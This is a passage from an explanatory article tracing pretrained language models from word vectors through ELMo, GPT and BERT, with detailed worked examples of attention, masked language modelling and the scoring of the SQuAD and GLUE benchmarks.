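# From ELMo and GPT-2 to DeBERTa: pretrained language models and the benchmarks that ranked them

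## Language models, pretraining and benchmark scores

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, or pieces of words, in text. Between 2018 and 2021, groups at the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and several universities built the language models ELMo, GPT, BERT, GPT-2, XLNet, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They first trained each network on a large body of ordinary text without a particular task in mind, a stage called pretraining. Then they applied it to tasks such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. To compare the models, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) used shared tests called benchmarks, mainly SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and they usually published a new model with a table of its scores.

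### Tokens and the next-word objective

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments, because a vocabulary of whole words always leaves out some surnames, typos and technical terms. A model can represent a rare word like "graupel" by combining fragments from its vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each token, the network stores a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and it does all later calculations on vectors.

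The classic way to train a language model is to have it predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text splits exactly into a product of such predictions:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "the", and "sat" 0.3 after "the cat". Then it gives "the cat sat" a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.0006. Training makes small changes to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that real text gets a higher probability. In practice, training reduces the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent and avoids multiplying thousands of tiny numbers. A model that predicts each word from the words before it is called autoregressive.

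Training a language model to predict the next word requires no labelling, since the text already contains the right answer. A shortage of labelled data had limited deep learning in NLP. A deep network has so many weights that it can fit a small dataset almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that most labelled datasets in NLP were small because annotation is expensive. Machine translation was the exception, with one dataset of more than seven million sentence pairs. Pretraining gets around the shortage by training the network once on cheap unlabelled text. A team then fine-tunes it by continuing to train all the weights on the labelled examples for one task, of which there may be only a few thousand.

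### Word vectors and the trouble with "bank"

The first generation of pretraining produced word vectors and nothing else. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two very simple networks, which became famous under the name of the software that implements them, word2vec. One network predicts a word from the averaged vectors of the four words before it and the four after. The other, skip-gram, does the reverse and predicts the neighbours from the word. Words that turn up in similar company end up with similar vectors, and some relations between words end up as directions: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the nearest word is "queen". (The search leaves out the words in the question itself, which helps.)

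Mikolov and colleagues kept their models simple so that training would be fast, and they could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. They also trained several designs on one smaller collection of text and tested them on analogies like the one with king and queen. Skip-gram got 55% of the questions about meaning right, compared with 9% for vectors from an older, more elaborate language model that had taken about eight weeks to train on a single processor.

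Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) reached a similar result in *GloVe* by counting how often each word occurs near each other word across a whole collection of text, then fitting vectors to the logarithms of the counts. Their example shows why counts carry meaning. In six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about a twelfth as likely, and "water", which is related to both, was 1.36 times as likely.

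Both methods are flawed because they produce a lookup table with only one vector per word. Google Research's *Open Sourcing BERT* gives the standard example: "bank" has the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river". Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* uses both senses in one sentence, "open a bank account on the river bank". The learned vector for "bank" is a compromise between the two senses, so another part of the system has to tell them apart. With word2vec or GloVe, that part was still trained from scratch on the small labelled dataset.

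### Recurrent networks and self-attention

A recurrent network processes tokens in order and maintains a running summary, its hidden state, which it computes at each step from the current token and the previous state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used version with learned gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step.

This does solve the problem of "bank", because the state after "river" feeds into the vector that comes out at "bank". It is slow, though. Step 50 cannot begin until step 49 has finished, and the chips that train neural networks are fast only when they can do a great many calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. Their design, the Transformer, lets every token draw on every other token directly, through an operation known as self-attention. To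 compute a new vector for "bank" in the phrase "river bank", it goes as follows:

1. The network multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices. Each token now has three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of the query of "bank" with the key of every token, "bank" included (multiply the two lists number by number and add up). The result is a score for each token. It divides every score by the square root of the key's length.
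3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds up the results. The sum is the output for "bank".

In symbols, with $q_i$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the query, key and value of token $i$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key:

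$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad a_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

If the scaled scores were 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank", the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the output would be 0.73 times the value of "river" plus 0.27 times the value of "bank". Replacing "river" with "savings" would change the output, so the same word gets a different vector in each sentence. The network can compute all positions at the same time because none of them needs another's output first.

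Dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps training from stalling. If the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64, so typical scores are around 8 or −8. Softmax on scores that large puts nearly all the weight on one token. Small changes to the network's parameters then barely change the output, which leaves very small gradients for training. Dividing by 8 brings typical scores back to around 1 or −1.

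A full Transformer layer runs several of these operations in parallel (eight "heads" in the original), each with its own matrices, and then passes every token's vector through a small ordinary network. The original model stacked six such layers. A weighted sum does not depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that encodes its position. Every token needs a score against every other, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets out. A passage of 500 tokens needs 250,000 scores per head, and a passage twice as long needs four times as many.

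In the steps above, each token can draw on context from both sides. A Transformer that works like this is an encoder. It cannot learn from plain next-word prediction, because the word it has to predict is already in its input. A decoder avoids this problem by using a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. In "open a bank account on the river bank", a decoder's vector for the first "bank" draws only on "open a bank", while an encoder can also use "account", the word that would settle the meaning. The decoder gives up this later context but can generate text by producing a token, adding it to the input, and predicting the next.

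The original Transformer was a translation system with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. GPT uses only the decoder, and BERT uses only the encoder. In *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the Transformer the standard architecture for large language models.

### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules. The data usually comes in three parts. Systems learn from the training set. Researchers use the development set to check their choices. Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) on every GLUE task and kept whichever did best on the development set. This selection slightly inflates the development score, even when everyone is honest, because the best of four results is partly due to luck. The test set is for the final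 score, and the organisers keep its answers private.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Rajpurkar and colleagues picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 that ranked highest by their links, and paid crowdworkers 9 dollars an hour to write the questions. The workers had about four minutes per paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text. The form blocked copy and paste to encourage them to use their own words. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph, so a system only has to find where the answer starts and stops. The data is split by article, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and test, so the test paragraphs come from articles outside the training set. For each development and test question, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at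 least two more answers from other workers.

Stanford University does not release the SQuAD test set. Teams submit their models, the organisers run them, and the scores appear on a public leaderboard. Other benchmarks, including GLUE, release the test questions and have teams upload their predictions to a server, which is less work for the organisers but easier to abuse. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021) used the second method for a class leaderboard. Some of its questions came from the public development set, so the instructors added new ones to catch anyone who had looked up the answers.

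SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of replies that are identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

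One question in the development set is "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?", and all three reference answers in Hugging Face's copy of the data are "Denver Broncos". Suppose a system replies "the Denver Broncos team". The official scoring script for version 1.1, which Hugging Face also hosts, first converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". That leaves "denver broncos team" to compare with "denver broncos". Exact match is 0 because the two differ. Two of the reply's three remaining words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3, and both of the reference's words are in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), or 0.8. A system that can only highlight text in the paragraph could not give that reply, but it could highlight "champion Denver Broncos", which scores the same. For each question, the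 script keeps the best score over the reference answers. It then averages over all questions and multiplies by 100.

To estimate human performance on SQuAD 1.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each test question as a person's reply and scored it against the remaining answers. People scored 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1. They lost points mostly because annotators chose the same answer but included different amounts of the surrounding text, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". A system can therefore beat the human score partly by learning how much text annotators tend to highlight. The system also has one more reference answer to match than the person had, which probably makes the human score slightly too low for comparison.

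The SQuAD paper's own system, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, reached 51.0 F1 on the test set. It found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its errors were often in choosing the exact span. The leaderboard for version 1.1 lists a higher human score than the paper does, at 82.3 exact match and 91.2 F1. The top entry, which LG AI Research submitted in July 2021, has 90.6 and 95.7.

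### Why researchers wanted one test for many tasks

A SQuAD score measures how well a system finds answers in Wikipedia paragraphs, but gives little indication of whether the same system can tell a negative film review from a positive one. For a long time this mattered less, because researchers mostly designed a model for one task and tested it on that task. Pretraining created a need for broader tests. A claim that a network has learned something about English in general has to be tested on many tasks, and those tasks should be chosen by someone other than the people making the claim.

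SentEval, an earlier collection of sentence tasks, accepted only systems that represent each sentence as a single vector. This excluded methods that compare two sentences word by word, and some of the tasks were already close to solved. Another earlier benchmark, decaNLP, recast ten tasks, including summarisation, as question answering, which was ambitious but far from how people then worked. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine existing English tasks, admitted any system that could handle a sentence or a pair of sentences, and ranked entries by their average score. They deliberately included tasks with very little training data, so that a system would do well only if it brought knowledge from elsewhere. The benchmark therefore favoured pretraining by design, and Wang and colleagues said they expected that separate models trained on each task with no outside knowledge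 would eventually stop being competitive.

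## Early 2018: ELMo's contextual word vectors and the GLUE benchmark

Early in 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). As with word2vec and GloVe, one team pretrained the word vectors and other teams plugged them into their own systems. But ELMo computes each vector from the whole sentence, so "bank" gets a different one beside "river" than beside "account". GLUE followed in April, and the strongest systems that GLUE's creators tested on it used ELMo.

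### How ELMo computes a vector

ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its spelling. It looks up a vector for each character and slides 2,048 learned filters over short runs of characters. One filter might respond to an ending such as "-ing". A few more layers compress the result to 512 numbers. This gives every word a vector, including typos and rare words like "graupel", even if it never occurred in the training text. The vector doesn't depend on context yet, so "bank" gets the same one in every sentence.

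Context comes from two stacks of LSTMs, each two layers deep. The forward stack reads from left to right and predicts the next word at every position. The backward stack reads from right to left and predicts the previous one. Training raises the sum of the log-probabilities that the two stacks give to the real words $t_1,\ldots,t_N$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{k-1})+\log p(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\ldots,t_N)\Big)$$

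If the forward stack gives "bank" in "open a bank account" a probability of 0.01 after "open a", and the backward stack gives it 0.2 before "account", then "bank" contributes ln 0.01 + ln 0.2, or about −6.2, to the log-likelihood. The two stacks share the character network and the output layer but have separate LSTM weights. Neither stack receives input from the other, and ELMo concatenates their vectors only at the end. *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021), a thesis that uses ELMo, describes the model as "shallowly-bidirectional", a criticism that BERT's designers also made.

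Peters and colleagues trained the network for ten passes over about 30 million sentences. To limit the computation needed to run it inside other systems, they took the best earlier language model of this type and halved its dimensions. The smaller model predicts words somewhat less accurately. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, which is in effect the number of equally likely words the model chooses among. ELMo's perplexity averages 39.7 over its two directions, compared with 30.0 for the larger forward model.

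After training, every word in a sentence has three vectors: the character-based one, $\mathbf{h}_{k,0}$, and one from each LSTM layer, $\mathbf{h}_{k,1}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{k,2}$, which join the forward and backward halves. Earlier work had used only the top layer. ELMo mixes all three, in proportions that depend on the task:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k^{\,task}=\gamma^{\,task}\sum_{j=0}^{2}s_j^{\,task}\,\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

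The weights $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ come from a softmax over three learned numbers. If those numbers were 0, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the lower LSTM layer would dominate. The scale $\gamma$, also a learned number, stretches or shrinks the whole vector to suit the system that receives it. When Peters and colleagues removed $\gamma$ from a version that used only the top layer, performance on one task fell well below its baseline and training on another failed completely.

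### Adding ELMo to existing systems

A typical question-answering system of 2017 began with a fixed vector for each word, often from GloVe, and passed these vectors to a recurrent network trained from scratch. To add ELMo, Peters and colleagues froze the weights of the pretrained network, ran the sentence through it, and appended each word's ELMo vector to its fixed vector. The longer vectors then went into the recurrent network. That network and the layers above it kept the same architecture and were trained on the labelled data as usual, along with the four mixing numbers.

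Adding a second ELMo vector, with its own mixing weights, at the output of the recurrent network improved results on some tasks, including SQuAD, but slightly hurt semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom). For most tasks, Peters and colleagues also trained the language model for one extra pass over the task's sentences, ignoring the labels, before freezing it. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, this cut perplexity from 72.1 to 16.8 and raised development accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. It made almost no difference to accuracy on film reviews.

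"Deep contextualized word representations" tested ELMo on six tasks. The scores below are for single systems on the test sets, with accuracy reported for SNLI and SST-5 and F1 for the rest.

| Task | What the system has to do | Previous best | Baseline | With ELMo | Gain | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a paragraph | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 24.9% |
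| SNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 0.7 | 5.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | Work out who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 17.2% |
| Coreference | Group the phrases that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 | 9.8% |
| Named entities | Mark people, places and organisations | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 2.06 | 21% |
| SST-5 | Rate a film-review sentence on five levels | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 6.8% |

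Relative error reduction is ELMo's gain as a share of the points the baseline fell short of 100. The SQuAD baseline was 18.9 points short, and ELMo's gain of 4.7 points is 24.9% of that.

Each system stayed the same apart from the added vectors, which is good evidence that the vectors caused the gains. The claim of a new best result on all six tasks is better supported for some tasks than for others. Five of the six baselines started below the best published system, so part of the gain on those tasks only made up the difference. ELMo beat the previous best by 3.2 points on coreference and 2.9 on semantic role labelling, but by only 0.1 on SNLI, less than the standard deviation of 0.17 between repeated runs.

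ELMo also reduced how much labelled data and training a system needed. A semantic role labeller with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the training set as one without it did with 10%. The labeller without ELMo took 486 passes over the data to reach its best development score, which the version with ELMo exceeded on its tenth pass.

### Syntax in the lower layer, word sense in the upper

Peters and colleagues examined what the vectors contained, starting with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors were words like "playing", "game" and "players", mostly to do with sport. The ELMo vector for "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder was close to its vector in another sentence about sport. When the sentence was about Broadway, the closest vector for "play" came from a sentence about actors in a successful play.

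To measure this, they took text in which annotators had marked each word's dictionary sense and averaged the ELMo vectors for each sense. They then gave each new word the sense whose average was nearest to its vector. Vectors from the upper LSTM layer scored 69.0 F1 and those from the lower layer 67.4, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first sense in the dictionary and 70.1 for the best specialised system. The lower layer did better when the task was to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on. A linear classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on its vectors and 96.8% on the upper layer's.

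The lower layer was 0.5 points better at syntax, and the upper layer was 1.6 points better at meaning. Each layer did well at both, which suggests that they specialize only slightly.

Mixing the layers brought a similarly modest benefit. On the SQuAD development set, the baseline scored 80.8 F1. Adding only ELMo's top layer raised the score to 84.7, and adding a learned mixture of all three layers raised it to 85.2. The contextual vectors from the top layer alone therefore provided nearly nine-tenths of the gain.

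The source of the context mattered more. CoVe, a rival from 2017, took its contextual vectors from the encoder of a translation system, which must be trained on sentences paired with their translations. Its vectors did worse than ELMo's on both probes, at both layers, and its reported gain on SQuAD was 1.8 points over a different baseline from ELMo's. ELMo's results suggested that plain text, which is far easier to collect than translations, was also better training data, although the two models differed in other ways too.

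### GLUE's nine tasks

Peters and colleagues had tested ELMo on six tasks they chose themselves, with a different base system for each, which made ELMo hard to compare with other kinds of pretraining. Wang and colleagues at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind built GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which gave every team the same nine tasks.

Four of the nine tasks concern entailment or have been converted into entailment tasks. A sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if someone who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. The table gives the size of each training set in Hugging Face's copy of the data. The RTE example is shortened from a real item in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GLUE's successor. The other examples are made up to show the format.

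| Task | Question | Example | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this acceptable English? | "The book was read Mary by." No | 8,551 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this review sentence positive or negative? | "A dull, shapeless thriller." Negative | 67,349 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | "Shares fell 4% on Monday." / "The stock lost 4% on Monday." Yes | 3,668 | Accuracy and F1 |
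| QQP | Do two questions from the site Quora ask the same thing? | "How do I learn Spanish fast?" / "Is Spanish hard to learn?" No | 363,846 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | "A man is playing a guitar." / "A man is playing an instrument." 4 out of 5 | 5,749 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | "The committee met on Tuesday." / "The committee has never met." Contradiction | 392,702 | Accuracy |
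| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | "Where was Ada Lovelace born?" / "Lovelace published her notes in 1843." No | 104,743 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | "Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died." / "Christopher Reeve had an accident." No | 2,490 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still hold with the pronoun filled in? | "Ben lent Carl money because he was broke." / "Ben was broke." No | 635 | Accuracy |

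Wang and colleagues made the QNLI task from SQuAD by pairing each question with sentences from its paragraph and asking only whether the sentence contained the answer. They chose the pairs so that a system could not succeed just by picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. MNLI has two test sets. One comes from the same genres as the training data, and the other comes from different genres, to check whether a system still works on them.

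### Scoring, submission and the diagnostic set

CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation, exists because accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. It counts true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, and a system accepts 60 of those 70 and correctly rejects 15 of the other 30. Its accuracy is 75%, but a system that accepted every sentence would get 70%. Its Matthews correlation is (60 × 15 − 15 × 10) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or about 0.38. A system that does no better than chance has a Matthews correlation of 0, and GLUE also gives it 0 on CoLA, which is why CoLA scores look so low next to those on the other tasks.

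GLUE scores each task out of 100, averaging the two metrics where a task has two. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so WNLI, with 146 test examples, counts as much as MNLI, with almost 20,000. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score by about 0.08 points, more than a hundred times as much as one more on MNLI.

For CoLA, QQP and MNLI, the organisers got the private test answers from the datasets' creators. The scoring website limited each user to two submissions a day. Without a limit, a team could submit hundreds of slightly different versions and keep whichever happened to fit the hidden answers best.

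Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set that does not count towards the score. It contains 550 pairs of sentences, which they labelled for entailment in both directions and tagged by the kind of knowledge they require: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, or facts and common sense. Many pairs share nearly all their words. For example, "Cape sparrows eat seeds" does not entail "Seeds eat cape sparrows", but a system that only counts shared words cannot tell the two sentences apart.

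The first systems did badly on GLUE's diagnostic set. The best result in the first version of the GLUE paper was 27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, while people averaged 80. Every system answered "entailment" for at least 65% of the examples, though it was the right answer for only 42%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the systems had learned to treat a large overlap in words as a sign of entailment. Adding ELMo did not help here, as a recurrent network scored 17 with it and 20 without it.

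### WNLI and the advantage of not trying

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built so that changing one word changes the answer. In "Ben lent Carl money because he was broke", "he" is Carl, but if "broke" is changed to "generous", "he" is Ben. Choosing correctly takes some knowledge of why people lend money, and counting which words occur together should not be enough.

The conversion produces one sentence pair for each person the pronoun could refer to. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues explain that the same premise often appears in both the training set and the development set, with a different hypothesis and the opposite label. The training set might pair the sentence about Ben's loan with "Carl was broke", which is entailed, while the development set pairs it with "Ben was broke", which is not. A network can easily memorise 635 examples, and if it has learned to label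 the sentence about the loan "entailment", it will get the development example wrong. TensorFlow's description of the dataset calls the development set adversarial "due to a data quirk", which suggests that the overlap was unintended.

In the GLUE paper's development results, this effect left a recurrent network trained on all nine tasks with only 7 of 71 WNLI examples right, or 9.9%. Always giving the more common answer got 56.3%. A score that far below chance means the network had learned a pattern that was very reliable in the training data but gave wrong answers on the development examples.

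WNLI's test set is also unbalanced. The answer is "not entailment" for 65.1% of its examples, so a system that ignores the sentences and always gives that answer scores 65.1. Almost none of the early systems did better, and many teams submitted that answer for every example. This was sensible, because a team that attempted the task and scored 50 would lose 15.1 points on WNLI and therefore 1.7 points on its GLUE score. For about the first year, one-ninth of the GLUE score mainly measured whether a team had noticed that giving the same answer every time scored better than attempting the task. Some later papers left WNLI out of their averages, so those averages are not comparable with the official nine-task score.

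### The launch baselines, and who the rules favoured

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues give two official GLUE scores as a baseline for later systems. The best system with neither joint training on several tasks nor pretraining beyond word vectors scored 63.7, and a system based on ELMo scored 66.5. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) estimated the human score at 87.1.

The baseline systems were recurrent networks that read GloVe or ELMo vectors, turned each sentence into a single vector, and passed the result to a small classifier. Some also used attention to compare words directly between the two sentences in a pair. The score of 66.5 came from training a separate network for each task. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found that training one network on all nine tasks together did no better. In the final version, joint training did do better, and a shared network with ELMo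 and attention averaged 70.0 on the test sets.

GLUE's rules gave developers a lot of freedom to use general pretrained models. They could choose any architecture, use one network for all nine tasks or a separate network for each, and pretrain on any text. They did not have to represent each sentence as a single vector. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that this openness had suited the methods that followed.

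Equal weighting also meant that five-ninths of the score came from CoLA, MRPC, STS-B, RTE and WNLI, which each have fewer than 10,000 training examples and together hold about 2% of GLUE's training data. A team could therefore improve its score only so much by collecting more labels for the big tasks. Accuracy on RTE, which has 2,490 examples, was around 56% when GLUE appeared, hardly better than chance. It had risen to 86.3% by July 2019, after pretrained models had come to dominate the leaderboard.

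ELMo benefited less from this than one might expect. On an early copy of the leaderboard in the GLUE paper, a plain recurrent network trained separately on each task scored 62.0, and the same kind of network with ELMo scored 66.2. About half of the difference comes from CoLA, where the score rose from 15.7 to 35.0. On STS-B and RTE, two of the tasks with little data, the version with ELMo scored between two and three points lower, and on MRPC it scored only about half a point higher. The drops are small and come from single runs, so they may be noise. They are also surprising, because Peters and colleagues had found that models with ELMo needed less labelled data. A plausible explanation is that ELMo supplied good word vectors, but the network that had to combine them into a judgement about two sentences still started from random weights and had only a few thousand examples to learn from.

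## Late 2018: GPT and BERT fine-tune one network for every task

A system built on ELMo needed a second network for each task, and most of that network started from random weights. OpenAI published GPT in June 2018 and Google published BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in October, and both removed nearly all of the second network. A team using either model adds one small output layer to the pretrained Transformer and fine-tunes every weight on the task's labelled examples. GPT's official GLUE score was 72.8, and BERT reached 80.5 a few months later.

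### GPT: a decoder trained on books

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT, a Transformer decoder with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. It learned to predict the next token from BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished novels and other books. ELMo's training text was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how a sentence depends on one several lines earlier. GPT trained on unbroken stretches of 512 tokens.

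A decoder takes a single run of text, while many tasks involve two sentences, or a passage with a question and several possible answers. Earlier systems used a different network for each format. Radford and colleagues rewrote the input instead. For entailment, they joined the premise and the hypothesis with a marker token between them, as in "The committee met on Tuesday", marker, "The committee has never met". For similarity, where neither sentence naturally comes first, they ran the network on both orders and added the two resulting vectors. For multiple choice, they built one sequence per answer and compared the scores.

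The output layer takes the vector $h_m$ of the last token, the only position in a decoder that can draw on the whole input, and turns it into a probability for each label $y$:

$$P(y\mid x_1,\ldots,x_m)=\mathrm{softmax}(h_m W_y)$$

MNLI has three possible answers, so the matrix $W_y$ has 768 × 3 = 2,304 entries. These entries and the vectors for the marker tokens are the only weights that start out random. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

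GPT beat the previous best result on nine of the twelve datasets that Radford and colleagues tried. It raised the score on CoLA from 35.0 to 45.4. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.0%, even though the earlier figure came from nine models voting together. GPT did poorly on RTE, where its 56.0% was close to chance and below the 61.7% of an older recurrent network trained on several tasks at once.

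To measure what pretraining contributed, Radford and colleagues trained the same Transformer on each task from random weights. Its test average over eight GLUE tasks, excluding WNLI, was 59.9, compared with 74.7 for GPT. STS-B fell from 82.0 to 30.9 and CoLA from 45.4 to 18.9, while MNLI, which has far more training data, fell only from 81.8 to 75.7. They also pretrained an LSTM in place of the Transformer, and it averaged 69.1. Removing pretraining therefore lowered GPT's average more than changing the architecture did.

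GPT's fine-tuning also included next-token prediction on the task's own text, at half the weight of the main objective. This mattered less, raising scores on QQP and the entailment tasks but lowering them on the other four. The average score was slightly higher without it, at 75.0.

Radford and colleagues also tried the pretrained network on some tasks before any fine-tuning. To judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. Performance on such tests rose steadily during pretraining. They suggested that a network learns parts of many tasks because doing so helps it predict text.

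### Why BERT hides words

GPT computes each word's vector without using the words after it. Devlin and colleagues considered this a poor fit for tasks like SQuAD, where a system has to judge each word of a paragraph in its full context. They wanted an encoder, which uses the words on both sides, but an encoder cannot learn from ordinary next-word prediction because each word would indirectly "see itself".

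Suppose an encoder has to predict "bank" in "open a bank account" from the words on both sides. Even if the position of "bank" can't use its own input vector, it can still get information about "bank" through the other words. In the first layer, the vector for "account" draws on "bank", and in the second layer, the position of "bank" draws on "account". The network could then score almost perfectly without learning anything about English. GPT and ELMo avoid this problem because neither mixes the two directions inside the network.

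Devlin and colleagues removed the word from the input altogether. This is masked language modelling, and it resembles the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from the 1950s. For each training sequence, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict those tokens and no others. Take this sentence, and assume that each word is one token:

"she opened a bank account in the small branch on the river bank because it was open late on Sundays"

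It has 20 tokens, so the procedure picks three, say "account", "river" and "late". It then decides separately for each one what the network will receive:

- With a probability of 80%, a special mask token replaces the word.
- With a probability of 10%, a random word from the vocabulary replaces it.
- With a probability of 10%, the word stays as it is.

All three become mask tokens about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). A less likely draw would mask "account", change "river" to "apple" and leave "late" alone. The input is then "she opened a bank MASK in the small branch on the apple bank because it was open late on Sundays", and the network must still output "account", "river" and "late" at those positions. With $M$ for the set of picked positions and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text, the loss is

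$$L=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 to the right words, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11) / 3, or about 1.03.

The random and unchanged words are there because the mask token never occurs in real tasks. If every word to be predicted were masked, training might not produce useful vectors for ordinary words. With the random and unchanged words included, any word might be wrong or need predicting, so the network needs a useful vector for every token. The rule made little difference to fine-tuned models. Masking all the picked words gave 84.3% on the MNLI development set, and the 80/10/10 rule gave 84.2%. The rule helped more when Devlin and colleagues froze the network and used its vectors to find names in text, where it raised F1 from 94.0 to 94.9.

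When a word is split into several tokens, masking only one of them can make it too easy to guess, as with the "am" in "phil", "am", "mon". In May 2019 Google released versions of BERT that mask all the tokens of a word together. According to the notes that accompany Google's BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), this raised the F1 of the larger, lower-case model on SQuAD 1.1 from 91.0 to 92.8.

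Hiding words also makes training less efficient, because the model predicts only 15% of the tokens in each sequence, while a decoder predicts all of them. BERT took slightly longer to converge than a left-to-right model, but its accuracy on MNLI was higher almost from the start.

### Sentence pairs and next-sentence prediction

Every input to BERT begins with a special token called CLS, for classification. Another token, SEP, marks the end of each sentence or passage. The network adds a learned vector to each token to indicate whether it belongs to the first or second text, and a vector for its position. An encoder can draw on the whole input from any position, so the final vector of CLS can represent the entire input even though CLS comes first.

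BERT's second pretraining objective, next-sentence prediction, used these tokens. In half of the training examples, the second text followed the first in the source, as "He bought a gallon of milk" might follow "The man went to the store". In the other half, it was a random passage, such as one about penguins. The network had to use the CLS vector to tell the two cases apart. Devlin and colleagues added this objective because question answering and entailment depend on how two texts relate, and predicting single words doesn't directly train a network to recognize that. BERT got 97% to 98% of these examples right, which probably means the task was too easy, since a random passage is usually about another subject.

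### Two sizes and four days of training

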